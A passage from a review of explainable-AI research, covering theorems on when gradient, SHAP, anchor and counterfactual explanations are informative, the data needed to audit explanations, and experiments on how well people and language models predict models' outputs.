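A gradient depends only on the model's behaviour very close to x₀, so its failure is perhaps unsurprising. SHAP uses much more of the model. In the version that Günther and colleagues analyse, which is also the most widely used, SHAP fixes some features at their values in x₀, draws the others from the data and averages the model's output. It repeats this for every subset of features and combines the averages into one score per feature. The scores add up to f(x₀) minus the model's average output, so they reveal that average.

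Even so, Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative on the set of decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP's scores depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, n random inputs almost certainly share no feature value with x₀. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore put each of them in its own tiny leaf, with whatever label the coin produced, and adjust its output elsewhere to restore the average.

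The result also holds for additive models, which add up a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be trees of unlimited depth. For additive models, each SHAP score is exactly the feature's contribution at x₀ minus its average contribution, but the scores do not determine what each feature contributes at any other value.

The proof wouldn't carry over directly to yes-or-no data, where inputs often share values. SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid, although Günther and colleagues prove this only for samples about as large as the number of cells. With forty features and two intervals per feature, that is about 1.1 trillion inputs.

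SHAP is also informative on trees with at most K levels, if n is large enough. Such a tree has at most 2ᴷ leaves. If a sample is arranged so that fitting its labels takes every leaf, the tree has none left to correct its average output, and the average that SHAP reveals rules the tree out.

Anchors with precision below 1 follow the same pattern. They aren't informative for trees of unlimited depth. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 allows errors on 5% of its region, and a tree can fit any finite set of contrary labels with leaves that together cover less than that 5%. For trees of limited depth, these anchors are informative when n is large enough. An anchor with a precision of 1 and nonzero coverage is informative even for trees of unlimited depth, because every tree consistent with it must give the same output throughout its region.

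Counterfactual explanations, which name an altered input with a different output, also vary in whether they are informative. An explanation that names the nearest such input is informative because every closer input must have the same output as x₀. One that names just any such input isn't informative on the large sets of functions.

Günther and colleagues add that non-informative explanations remain non-informative however many are combined. This isn't true of anchors whose precision is known exactly. Suppose one anchor for a refusal covers 10% of applicants with a precision of 0.90, and a wider anchor that contains it covers 20% with a precision of 0.95. Each is wrong for exactly 1% of all applicants. All of the wider anchor's errors must therefore lie inside the narrower one, so the model refuses practically everyone in the rest of the wider region. Neither anchor alone shows this, though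 precision estimated from samples wouldn't support such an exact inference.

### How much of the conjecture is proved

These results grew out of an informal conjecture that a model with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple. Günther and colleagues describe their paper as a first version of a proof, but their results are narrower than the conjecture in three ways.

These results concern sets of functions, not individual models. If a bank's model is linear and the officer knows this, the gradient reveals everything, but it isn't informative if the officer knows only that the model is differentiable. The model is equally simple in both cases, so the difference comes from the officer's prior knowledge.

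Perfect anchors are also an exception to the conjecture if "useful" means "informative". A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so the path to a leaf is a perfect anchor for every input there. By Günther and colleagues' result, each of these anchors is informative, even if the tree has a trillion leaves. However, someone who can only query a model can't establish from a finite number of queries that an anchor is perfect, unless they know more about the model. The result for imperfect anchors is therefore more relevant to methods like that of Ribeiro and colleagues, which accept a precision of 0.95.

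"Simple" has a much weaker meaning here than in Lipton's test. Gradients are informative on functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a bounded rate. These include networks far too large for a person to work through, and Günther and colleagues mention accurate image classifiers of this kind. SHAP is informative on trees with at most forty levels, which can have 1.1 trillion leaves. So even if the conjecture were fully proved, useful explanations wouldn't show that a model is simulatable.

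### Checking explanations from outside

An explanation can rule out functions only if it is true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask how much data outsiders need to check whether explanations are true. Their auditor receives n inputs drawn from the population, with the model's output and local explanation for each, but can't query the model on other inputs. The auditor uses this data to estimate the share of inputs whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ.

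Auditing is difficult because the auditor has to see several inputs from the same region. Suppose that in one case every explanation is wrong on 5% of its region, and in another half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong on 10%. If γ is 6%, none of the explanations exceed it in the first case and half do in the second. But an auditor who sees only one new applicant per region finds that the explanations are wrong for 5% of applicants in both cases, and so can't tell the two cases apart.

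Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg extend this idea to auditors who see more inputs per region. They construct two lists of error rates that produce exactly the same pattern of outputs as long as the auditor sees fewer than a certain number of inputs in each region. If the auditor's tolerance is 0.01, each list has 24 rates, and an auditor who sees 23 inputs from a region still learns nothing about which list is in use.

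Their lower bound depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of inputs that any explanation's region contains. With a tolerance of ε for both the threshold and the estimated share, any auditor can fail with a probability of at least one third if

n ≤ 1 / (2592 · ε · λ^(1 − 8ε)).

The constants come from the proof, which also assumes that λ is smaller than ε². With a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 12,800 inputs if the smallest region contains one input in a million, about 7.4 million if it contains one in a billion, and about 4.2 billion if it contains one in a trillion. For small tolerances, the bound grows almost in proportion to 1/λ.

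They also describe an auditor that succeeds with any chosen probability below 1 if it has enough data, and the amount it needs also grows in proportion to 1/λ. But the two bounds differ greatly. For γ = 0.05, the same tolerance and one input in a million, the proof's constants require about 590 trillion inputs to guarantee a two-thirds chance of success. Much of that number comes from the strict tolerance, which requires the auditor to distinguish a local loss of 4.95% from one of 5.05%.

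How serious this is depends on the size of the regions and on the auditor's access to the model. A bank with a million applicants could easily supply 12,800, so the lower bound alone doesn't rule out an audit when the smallest region contains one applicant in a million. In the experiments by Ribeiro and colleagues, the average anchor covered at least 1.1% of the inputs, far more than the proof's assumption allows, although λ depends on the smallest anchor rather than the average. An auditor who could query the model on realistic inputs from inside a chosen region would also avoid most of the difficulty, because about 18,400 queries would be enough to estimate a rule's precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however small its region.

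The region where a local explanation applies can be extremely small, however, even for a simple model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres very close together, with a classifier that labels the inner and outer spheres positive and the middle one negative. They explain a point on the outer sphere with a linear surrogate that applies inside a ball. Either the surrogate is wrong on at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all inputs, where d is the number of features. With twenty features, that is less than one input in a billion.

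Yet a person can run this classifier by squaring the twenty feature values, adding them up and comparing the total with two thresholds. The sum needs many decimal places because the spheres are so close, but with a suitable calculator it would take minutes. The classifier is therefore simulatable, although it has no linear local explanation that is both reasonably accurate and applicable to more than a minute share of the inputs. Together with the lookup table, which had an excellent local explanation but wasn't simulatable, it shows that neither simulatability nor a good local explanation implies the other.

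### Inferring behaviour from feature scores

SHAP doesn't fit the auditing framework, because its scores don't come with a region or a classifier. People still use the scores to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether the scores allow such predictions, which makes it close to a mathematical study of counterfactual simulation.

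The results concern feature scores from methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at x and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the same score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to x.

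If a model has only one feature, say the credit score, completeness requires that feature's SHAP score to equal the output at x minus the average output. If the output rises steeply around a credit score of 650 but is very high for some distant credit scores, the average can exceed the output at 650, which makes the SHAP score negative. A reader who takes this to mean that a higher credit score would lower the output gets the direction wrong, because the SHAP score compares x with the whole population, not just with nearby credit scores.

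Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, at any input x, a feature's score can take any value whatever the model's behaviour within a distance δ of x as that feature changes. For each combination of behaviour and score, there is a model with both, provided the set of possible models is rich enough. The proof keeps the behaviour near x unchanged and adds linear pieces further away to produce the chosen score. Ordinary neural networks can represent such functions.

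It follows that someone who sees only the score can't reliably distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Bilodeau and colleagues express this through the test's specificity, the lowest probability of accepting the first behaviour among models that have it, and its sensitivity, the lowest probability of rejecting the first behaviour among models that have the second. For any rule that a reader applies to the score,

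specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Ignoring the score and tossing a coin already reaches the bound, so no rule for reading the score has a better guarantee than guessing. Plain gradients do better at distinguishing a model that is sensitive to a feature from one that isn't. They always succeed for small enough changes, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail even then. Gradients succeed because they describe the model's behaviour close to x, which is what this task is about.

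### Assumptions that restore information

One objection to all these theorems is that they concern the worst models in very large sets. Nobody trains a network to follow an arbitrary table outside one region, or to have ripples at exactly the inputs a user asks about. If real models are more regular, explanations may reveal more about them than the theorems imply.

Much of this objection is right, and the theorems show which kinds of regularity would help. SHAP and imperfect anchors are informative on trees of limited depth. Gradient explanations are informative on functions whose gradients are bounded and change slowly, but bounded gradients alone aren't enough. The developer can also state the missing regularity as part of the explanation. Günther and colleagues call a gradient explanation locally stable if it comes with a radius r and a number δ such that, within r of x₀, the gradients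 at two inputs differ by at most δ times the distance between them. Such an explanation is informative on all differentiable functions with bounded gradients. The user then has to trust the developer's statement or find a way to check it.

With an assumption about smoothness, simply querying the model can also work. Bilodeau and colleagues suppose that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. To find out whether a change of up to δ in one feature can move the output by ε or more, a user samples n altered inputs and checks whether any of them moves the output that far. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive model with a probability of at least

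1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect a sensitive model with 92% probability. If ten features can change together, the same task takes roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The same smoothness assumption doesn't make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable, because the models they fail on can also satisfy it.

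The failures also occur in simpler sets of functions. Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, where n is now a fixed power and a comes from a standard normal distribution. Take n = 2 and a baseline with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The score is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only if a exceeds 2.5, but the output rises with x whenever a exceeds 0.5. The score therefore has the wrong sign for about 30% of the models. This share depends heavily on the baseline, and falls to about 8% if the mean is 0.7 and the mean square stays the same. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that linear feature attribution also can't model some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. Scores for groups of features avoid the problem.

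Experiments on trained networks answer the objection more directly. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded how the output changed. They tested whether the score an explanation method gave a feature predicted whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME were much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but no method was much better than guessing on the image datasets.

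These results suggest that the theorems matter in practice, at least for SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They also suggest that regularity in a model helps, since Bilodeau and colleagues attribute the better results on tabular data to simpler learned functions. However, each test used the score of only one feature for one input, and a person who sees all the scores and several examples might do better.

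A method can also fail to use information that is available to it. The theorems of Günther and colleagues assume that explanations are computed exactly, while LIME and the usual version of SHAP estimate theirs from a limited number of queries. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) treat those queries as a communication channel with limited capacity. They find a range of numbers of queries for which an ideal decoder could recover a reliable explanation but the standard fitting procedures behind LIME and SHAP fail.

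### Information and prediction

None of these results measures how well a person predicts a model. Günther and colleagues leave the human recipient out of their theory, and regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Anchors show that it isn't sufficient. On trees of unlimited depth, a perfect anchor with coverage c lowers the complexity from 1 to 1 − c/2. An anchor that covers one input in a million lowers it to 0.9999995 and so counts as informative, but it would help a person with only one prediction in a million.

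Informativeness isn't necessary for prediction either. An anchor that covers half of all inputs with a precision of 0.999 isn't informative on trees of unlimited depth, because the trees consistent with it can still fit any finite set of labels. Yet a person who follows it will be right about 99.9% of the inputs in its region. SHAP, which is also uninformative on these trees, can help in a similar way. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, a negative output means refusal, and the scores show that the average output is −0.9, then the model refuses at least 90% of applicants, and someone who always predicts refusal will be right at least that often.

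The two measures give different results because they involve choosing the function and drawing the inputs in opposite orders. To calculate Rademacher complexity, one draws the inputs first and then picks whichever remaining function fits the labels best, so that function can make all its permitted errors on exactly those inputs. In a simulation test, the model is already fixed when the experimenter draws the inputs, so an anchor's few errors rarely fall on them. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that users can't deduce anything tangible from a non-informative explanation. If an anchor's stated precision is correct, its users can deduce how often they will be right on inputs from the same distribution.

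## Experiments with people

The theorems concern what an ideal reader could infer from an explanation. Real people forget things, lose patience and make arithmetic mistakes, so we need experiments to find out how well they predict a model's output, even when they could in principle run the model by hand.

### When people see the whole model

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and asked each of them to simulate a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three nodes per hidden layer. The models classified invented data with two to five features that had no real-world meaning, so nobody could answer from general knowledge. People followed the tree on a flow chart and, for the other two models, filled in a worksheet that led them through every multiplication and addition. They then had to predict the model's output for the same input with one feature changed.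 Their earlier working stayed on the screen, but the worksheet had no blanks for a second calculation.

This second question is a kind of counterfactual simulation in which the explanation is the model itself. The researchers balanced the inputs so that random answers would be right half the time on either question. The change altered the correct output in half the cases, so people couldn't do well by repeating their first answer. The analysis included the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had really tried. The table gives the number who answered correctly.

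| Model | Original input | Altered input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The network's 54% on altered inputs was not significantly better than chance after a correction for the 28 statistical tests that Slack and colleagues considered. Without the correction, it would be slightly but significantly better than chance, with a p-value of about 0.03.

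Of the 556 people who got the network's first output right, 219 got the second one wrong. Someone who can follow a model's steps may therefore still be unable to foresee what a change will do. A person can run the network just by carrying out the steps in order, but has to know which steps matter to foresee the effect of a change. In an example from Slack and colleagues, one feature falls from −85 to −89. The network's second layer computes three totals and sets any negative total to zero. Two of them are −221 and −85, and the change only lowers them further. The third doesn't depend on the input. The output therefore stays the same, and someone who saw this could answer without any new arithmetic.

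How often people have one ability without the other is hard to tell, because lucky guesses on the first question could account for many of the 219 failures. People may also have foreseen the effect of the change more often than the 54% figure indicates. The 337 people who got both questions about the network right and the 212 who got both wrong, together 59% of participants, all judged correctly whether the change would alter the output. Some errors on the second question therefore came from building on a wrong first answer.

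People's equal scores on the two questions about the tree don't show much foresight either, because they could follow the flow chart again for the second question. Even with the flow chart, nearly a quarter of them got the tree's first output wrong, and accuracy fell as the path through the tree got longer. Some people spent more than half an hour on a single network. Many people therefore can't do what Lipton's definition requires, even with models of a few dozen operations.

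In that experiment, people had to do the calculation on a worksheet, whereas *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) studied people who could see a model but didn't have to run it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. On ordinary test apartments, the two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same predictions after rounding, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

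The two-feature model is easy to run. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group, including one group that had no model. The groups with a model first studied ten apartments and the model's predictions for them, then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. People who saw the two weights made smaller errors than the other groups, as the researchers had expected.

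People who saw all eight weights made larger errors than any other group, including people who saw no weights and had only the ten examples to go by. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, but a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high gave the same result. An eight-feature linear model requires only eight multiplications and a few additions, so a person with a pencil could run it in a few minutes. It therefore passes Lipton's test, but showing it to people made them worse at predicting it. A low score in a simulation test doesn't show that a model is opaque, because people may not simulate a model even when they could.

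The researchers also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the two-feature model predicts a price of $1,516,000. The model ignores the odd ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and its price is far too high for a one-bedroom apartment. After seeing the prediction, people estimated the price themselves. In the first two experiments, the estimates of those who could see the model's weights were closer to its mistaken price than the estimates of those who couldn't.

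Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. People who had just simulated the model well might have anchored on its inflated price, and the numbers might have distracted them from the strange layout. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, nobody had to simulate the model, which removed the first possible cause, but people who saw the weights again corrected the model's mistakes less. A message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms removed most of this difference, and what remained wasn't statistically significant. Distraction therefore seems to be at least part of the explanation.

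Predicting a model well can even conflict with judging it well. In the first two experiments, people who couldn't see the weights apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they predicted a lower price than it actually gave. Their predictions were wrong about the model but closer to a sensible price. Transparency can still help people find mistakes. The researchers chose the strange apartments because they could see the large weight on bathrooms and work out where it would cause errors. They had the time and a reason to study the weights, whereas the participants were answering one question after another.

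### When people see only explanations

Explanations of an opaque model may help people predict it, even if people often fail to predict models they can see in full. An explanation can be much simpler than the model, and people may be allowed to make no prediction for inputs it doesn't cover. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed this when they tested anchors with 26 students who had taken, or were taking, a machine learning course.

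The students predicted the outputs of models of income and rearrest, and of a system that answers questions about a picture, which they tried with two pictures. For income and rearrest, they first browsed ten of the model's predictions without explanations and then predicted its output for ten new inputs. They did the same after seeing one explanation and again after two. Each student had anchors for one of these datasets and LIME for the other. The researchers told them to predict only when they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of inputs for which they made a prediction, which the paper calls perceived coverage, and the precision of those predictions, also in per cent.

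| Task | No explanation: predicted | Precision | One LIME explanation: predicted | Precision | One anchor: predicted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 79.6 | 54.8 | 89.2 | 68.3 | 43.1 | 100.0 |
| Rearrest | 63.5 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 98.1 | 24.6 | 97.8 |
| First picture | 39.8 | 61.5 | 71.5 | 57.5 | 31.9 | 93.0 |
| Second picture | 30.8 | 68.4 | 54.2 | 76.3 | 27.3 | 98.9 |

With one anchor, the students made predictions for only 25% to 43% of the inputs, but 93% to 100% of those predictions were right. With LIME, they made predictions more often in every task, and 57.5% to 98.1% of them were right. Predictions were also faster with anchors, taking 4 to 14 seconds on average with one anchor and 9 to 29 seconds with one LIME explanation.

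Multiplying the two percentages gives roughly the share of outputs people predicted correctly. Out of 100 inputs from the income data, students without an explanation predicted about 44 correctly and 36 wrongly, and declined to predict 20. With one anchor, they predicted 43 correctly and none wrongly, and declined to predict 57. For rearrest, correct predictions fell from about 53 to 24, and wrong ones from 11 to fewer than one. Anchors mainly helped people recognize when they could not predict the output.

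LIME sometimes did better than anchors. After one explanation for rearrest, students with LIME were as precise as those with anchors, and their perceived coverage was more than twice as high. After two explanations for income, students with LIME made predictions for 78.5% of inputs with a precision of 89.9%, compared with 62.3% and 87.4% for students with anchors. But after a second LIME explanation for rearrest, precision fell from 98.1% to 72.9%. Each figure comes from about 13 students who had seen only one or two explanations, so such large swings are unsurprising. The consistently high precision after one anchor is more convincing than any single comparison.

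Perceived coverage also differs from the coverage of the anchors themselves. For the simulated users, the average anchor covered between 7.6% and 10.7% of the income data, depending on the model, while the students made predictions for 43.1% of it. Either the students saw unusually broad anchors, or they also drew on the predictions they had browsed earlier. The paper reports only perceived coverage for the students, so it is unclear how much of their success came from the anchors.

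### When people have to answer

Hase and Bansal criticised parts of this design. If a model is usually right, people can predict its output by guessing the true answer, without having learned anything about the model. And if people can decline to answer, a very narrow explanation can still have high precision. Their own tests therefore required an answer to every question and used inputs on which the model was right exactly half the time, so someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. They also tested people on different inputs from the ones they explained, because an explanation can reveal the output for its own input.

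They tested 32 trained undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 responses. The students predicted the output of a network that classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, or of one that used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The tabular data came from the same source as the income data in the anchors study, and the network had the same architecture as the one Ribeiro and colleagues used with simulated users.

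In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They couldn't look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, students also saw the original input's true label. They predicted the model's output for each altered input, first without the explanation and then with it.

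Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested three other kinds of explanation. The first shows a series of small edits to the input that together change the model's output. The second comes from a network that classifies each input by finding the most similar of its stored examples, called prototypes, and it shows the user that prototype. The third combines the other four. The table gives the uplifts in percentage points. The columns for text and tabular data pool both tests, and the columns for the tests pool both kinds of data.

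| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 11.25 | 5.70 | 5.25 |
| Anchors | 1.71 | 5.01 | 0.86 | 5.66 |
| Prototypes | 3.68 | 1.68 | −2.64 | 9.53 |
| Series of edits | −1.93 | 5.27 | −0.92 | 2.48 |
| Combination | 3.80 | 0.33 | −2.07 | 7.36 |

Only two uplifts were statistically significant: LIME's 11.25 points on tabular data (p = 0.014) and the prototypes' 9.53 points in the counterfactual tests (p = 0.032). With twenty comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, though, about one would be significant by chance if no explanation had any effect. Students also saw the same examples and questions again in the second round, so practice could have contributed to an uplift, although it would have helped every method.

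The prototype explanation shows people a real step in the network's computation, although it doesn't show how the network measures similarity. The prototype result therefore isn't evidence about surrogates either.

Anchors produced no significant uplift in any column. An anchor can be of little use when people have to answer even if it doesn't apply. In one question, the model had rated a review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the anchor no longer applied. In the anchors study, students could answer "I don't know", but here they had to guess. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct after people saw the explanations.

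Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings didn't predict whether the students would answer correctly. The combined explanation got some of the highest ratings, but its uplift on tabular data was only a third of a point.

### How much does declining matter?

Anchors did very well in one study and showed no clear benefit in the other. The rule for declining to answer could produce such a difference, as the accuracy formula from the discussion of coverage shows. Suppose the students in the anchors study had tossed a coin whenever they answered "I don't know". On the income data, anchors would still have come first, with an overall accuracy of about 72%, compared with 66% for LIME and 54% without an explanation. On the rearrest data, accuracy would have been about 62% with anchors, which is worse than the 71%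 without an explanation and the 77% with LIME. Real people would probably guess better than a coin on the inputs they had declined, but the same answers can still produce opposite rankings depending on how declined inputs are treated.

The formula can also roughly estimate the uplift in Hase and Bansal's study. Their students predicted 70.7% of the outputs for tabular data correctly before they saw explanations. If anchors let them predict the outputs for 43.1% of inputs perfectly, as in the anchors study, the uplift would be 0.431 × (1 − 0.707), or 12.6 points. If an anchor covered 7.6% of inputs with a precision of 95.6%, the averages for simulated users with this kind of network, the uplift would be 1.9 points. The measured uplift was 5.0 points, and its 95% confidence interval, from about −3.6 to 13.6, includes both estimates.

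Low coverage could therefore explain the disappointing result for anchors, but the data don't establish that it does, because the studies differed in too many other ways. Hase and Bansal's students saw 16 explanations in the forward test instead of one or two, and had to remember them. The model got half of the test inputs wrong, and an anchor may be less precise on those than on ordinary inputs. The counterfactual test had no equivalent in the anchors study. The interval for anchors is wide enough to include LIME's uplift of 11.25 points, so the study doesn't show that anchors were worse than LIME. A direct test would give everyone the same anchors and questions, and let only half of the participants decline to answer.

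Whether people should be allowed to decline to predict depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A bank officer who can pass a difficult case to a colleague is like Ribeiro and colleagues' students, so the right measure is precision on the cases the officer does predict. Someone who has to anticipate everything a model does is more like Hase and Bansal's students. How often people decline is also evidence about transparency, because a person who can run the whole model never has to decline. The students with one anchor declined between 57% and 75% of the time.

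### Transparent and opaque models on the same task

None of these experiments compares a transparent model with an explained opaque one. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) came close in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. They trained a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, and BERT, a large neural network for text, to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones. The models were right 87.8% and 89.8% of the time, respectively. People are right only about 60% of the time, so participants couldn't predict the models' answers simply by spotting the fakes themselves.

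The 173 participants first guessed a model's output for a review. They then edited the review to make the model less confident in that output, and watched its confidence change as they typed. During training, some of them also saw explanations as highlighted words, but never while they were guessing. For the logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's real weights. For BERT, they came from LIME, Integrated Gradients or a linear surrogate for the whole network, which agreed with BERT on 88.2% of a large set of reviews.

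No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. People who saw the weights of the logistic regression predicted 54.5% of its outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who didn't. For BERT, accuracy ranged from 55.7% to 60.5% with explanations, compared with 57.1% without. The supposedly transparent model was no easier to predict than the opaque one. This is weaker evidence against transparent models than it seems, because a model with a weight for every word in its vocabulary is far too large for a person to keep in mind, as Lipton had warned about linear models with many inputs. Participants also had no chance to add up the weights for the review they were judging.

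The editing task gave a different result. One group saw the highlights from BERT's linear surrogate and a list of the 40 words with the strongest weights. After the explanations were removed, this group's edits reduced BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 points for people who had never seen explanations. Their edits also reversed BERT's output for 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 12.4%. People who had seen LIME or Integrated Gradients explanations did not show this benefit afterward. For the logistic regression, seeing the real weights raised the average reduction from 5.9 to 8.9 points, a gain of borderline statistical significance.

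The people who were best at manipulating BERT were no better than others at predicting its output. They had learned which words shift the output in each direction, which is enough to change the output by editing a review, but not to work out the combined effect of all the review's words. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, by contrast, some people worked out a network's output correctly but couldn't say how a change would affect it. A test of only one of these abilities can therefore miss the other.

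A more recent experiment separates errors in the surrogate from errors by the people who use it. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict the outputs of a small neural network that used six features to judge the quality of wines or to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The explanation was a surrogate for the whole network. One group saw a decision tree with at most three levels, another saw a linear model with at most six weights, and a third saw both. The researchers chose the test inputs so that each surrogate agreed with the network on 90% of them, so anyone who applied a surrogate without mistakes would score 90%.

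People did considerably worse, correctly predicting 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine with the tree in front of them. If their mistakes were unrelated to the surrogate's errors, they departed from the tree's answer in roughly 14% of cases for mushrooms and 19% for wine. When they had to remember the tree, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both tasks. The linear model was harder to use for mushrooms, where people scored 65.6% with the weights in view, but easier to remember for wine, where they scored 72.3% from memory. All of these people had passed a comprehension test that excluded another 300.

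The surrogates here are as small as models get, yet people made more errors in following them than the surrogates made in imitating the network. How well someone can predict an opaque model from a surrogate therefore depends on the person as well as the surrogate. The study had no group that predicted a transparent model, so it doesn't show whether people would have done any better if the tree had been the model itself. They would at least have avoided the 10% of cases in which the surrogate was wrong.

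*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same data, using computed predictors instead of people. It measures how well each one predicts the true outcomes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The opaque model reached 0.917, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature reached 0.900, and a predictor built from the opaque model's SHAP explanations reached 0.895. The explanations therefore contained nearly as much information about the task as the interpretable model did. However, a computer extracted that information without making mistakes or forgetting, and Rawshan and colleagues' results suggest that people would lose much of it.

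### Predicting without knowing the rule

Hase and Bansal took correct predictions as a sign of understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely predicting a model is related to knowing its rule. They showed 200 people graphs of a fluctuating line and asked them to predict how an AI would classify each one. No real AI was involved, and the class depended only on whether the researchers had hidden a small peak or a small valley in the line. Because the rest of the line had similar peaks and valleys, people needed a coloured highlight to find the right place. The highlight was the same for both classes, so it didn't reveal the class.

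One group saw a highlight that covered exactly the right part of the line. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlight so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that part. After 20 practice trials with feedback, people predicted 20 new cases without the highlight. Average accuracy was 69.0% with a fully correct highlight, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where chance was 50%. In the group with fully correct highlights, some people scored very well, but others couldn't work out how to use the highlight and stayed near chance.

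Afterwards, people described the pattern they thought the AI used. In the group with correct highlights, 23 of the 51 people had predicted at least 80% of the cases correctly. Only 12 of these 23 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described a wrong pattern, such as the overall trend of the line, and two gave no pattern. Naming the correct pattern was a more reliable sign of accurate prediction than the reverse, since 12 of the 14 people who named it also reached 80%.

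As Baer and colleagues point out, some of the other 11 may have known the rule without being able to put it into words. Or they may have learned to associate the shape under the highlight with a class, which is enough for the task. Either way, an experimenter who saw only their scores couldn't have told them apart from the people who knew the rule. The rule was also very simple, and the highlight directly marked the evidence for it.

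People's own sense of understanding was an even poorer guide. In the groups with 70% and 55% overlap, average accuracy was close to chance, yet 40% and 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With correct highlights, 59% agreed.

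## Experiments with language models as predictors

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as the simulators. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The language model first receives a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the model it has to predict. It then receives examples of that model's outputs, sometimes with an explanation of each one. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new examples. It receives no explanations for these, because they could reveal the outputs. The researchers ran this procedure in 24,560 settings, with 20 predictions in each, for about seven dollars. They don't think it replaces studies with people, but it can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people.

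Using a language model as the simulator doesn't make the explained models any more transparent. Many of them are language models too, and even Vicuna-7B, one of the smaller ones, has seven billion parameters. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 220 years to process a single word of a question. Nobody outside the company could do this calculation for a commercial model such as GPT-5.2, because its parameters are secret. No simulator in these experiments predicts a model's output by working through its computation, so a correct prediction has to come from the explanation, the examples or the simulator's prior knowledge.

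### Predicting the task instead of the model

In 2026, Poché and colleagues tried to separate these sources. They had four language models, each with at most 15 billion parameters, simulate text classifiers on six datasets. One classifier, for example, judged film reviews, and another inferred people's occupations from short biographies. They chose inputs so that each classifier was right on half of them, as Hase and Bansal had done with students.

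In the simplest condition, the simulators saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes. They had no information about the classifier, not even an example of its outputs, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The inputs were balanced so that the classifier was right on half of them. A simulator that scored above 0.7 must therefore have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. It can do this without knowing the classifier if both misread the same texts, for instance because a biography is ambiguous or its official label is wrong. Simulators can therefore still gain from making the same mistakes as the classifier, even though balancing the inputs keeps them from scoring above 0.5 just by giving the true answers.

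Explanations added little to these scores. The researchers tried LIME's word weights, short justifications written by another language model, and concepts, which are patterns in the classifier's internal activity described by the words that trigger them. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised the score by one to three points. LIME significantly helped only one simulator, and the justifications helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower with every kind of explanation.

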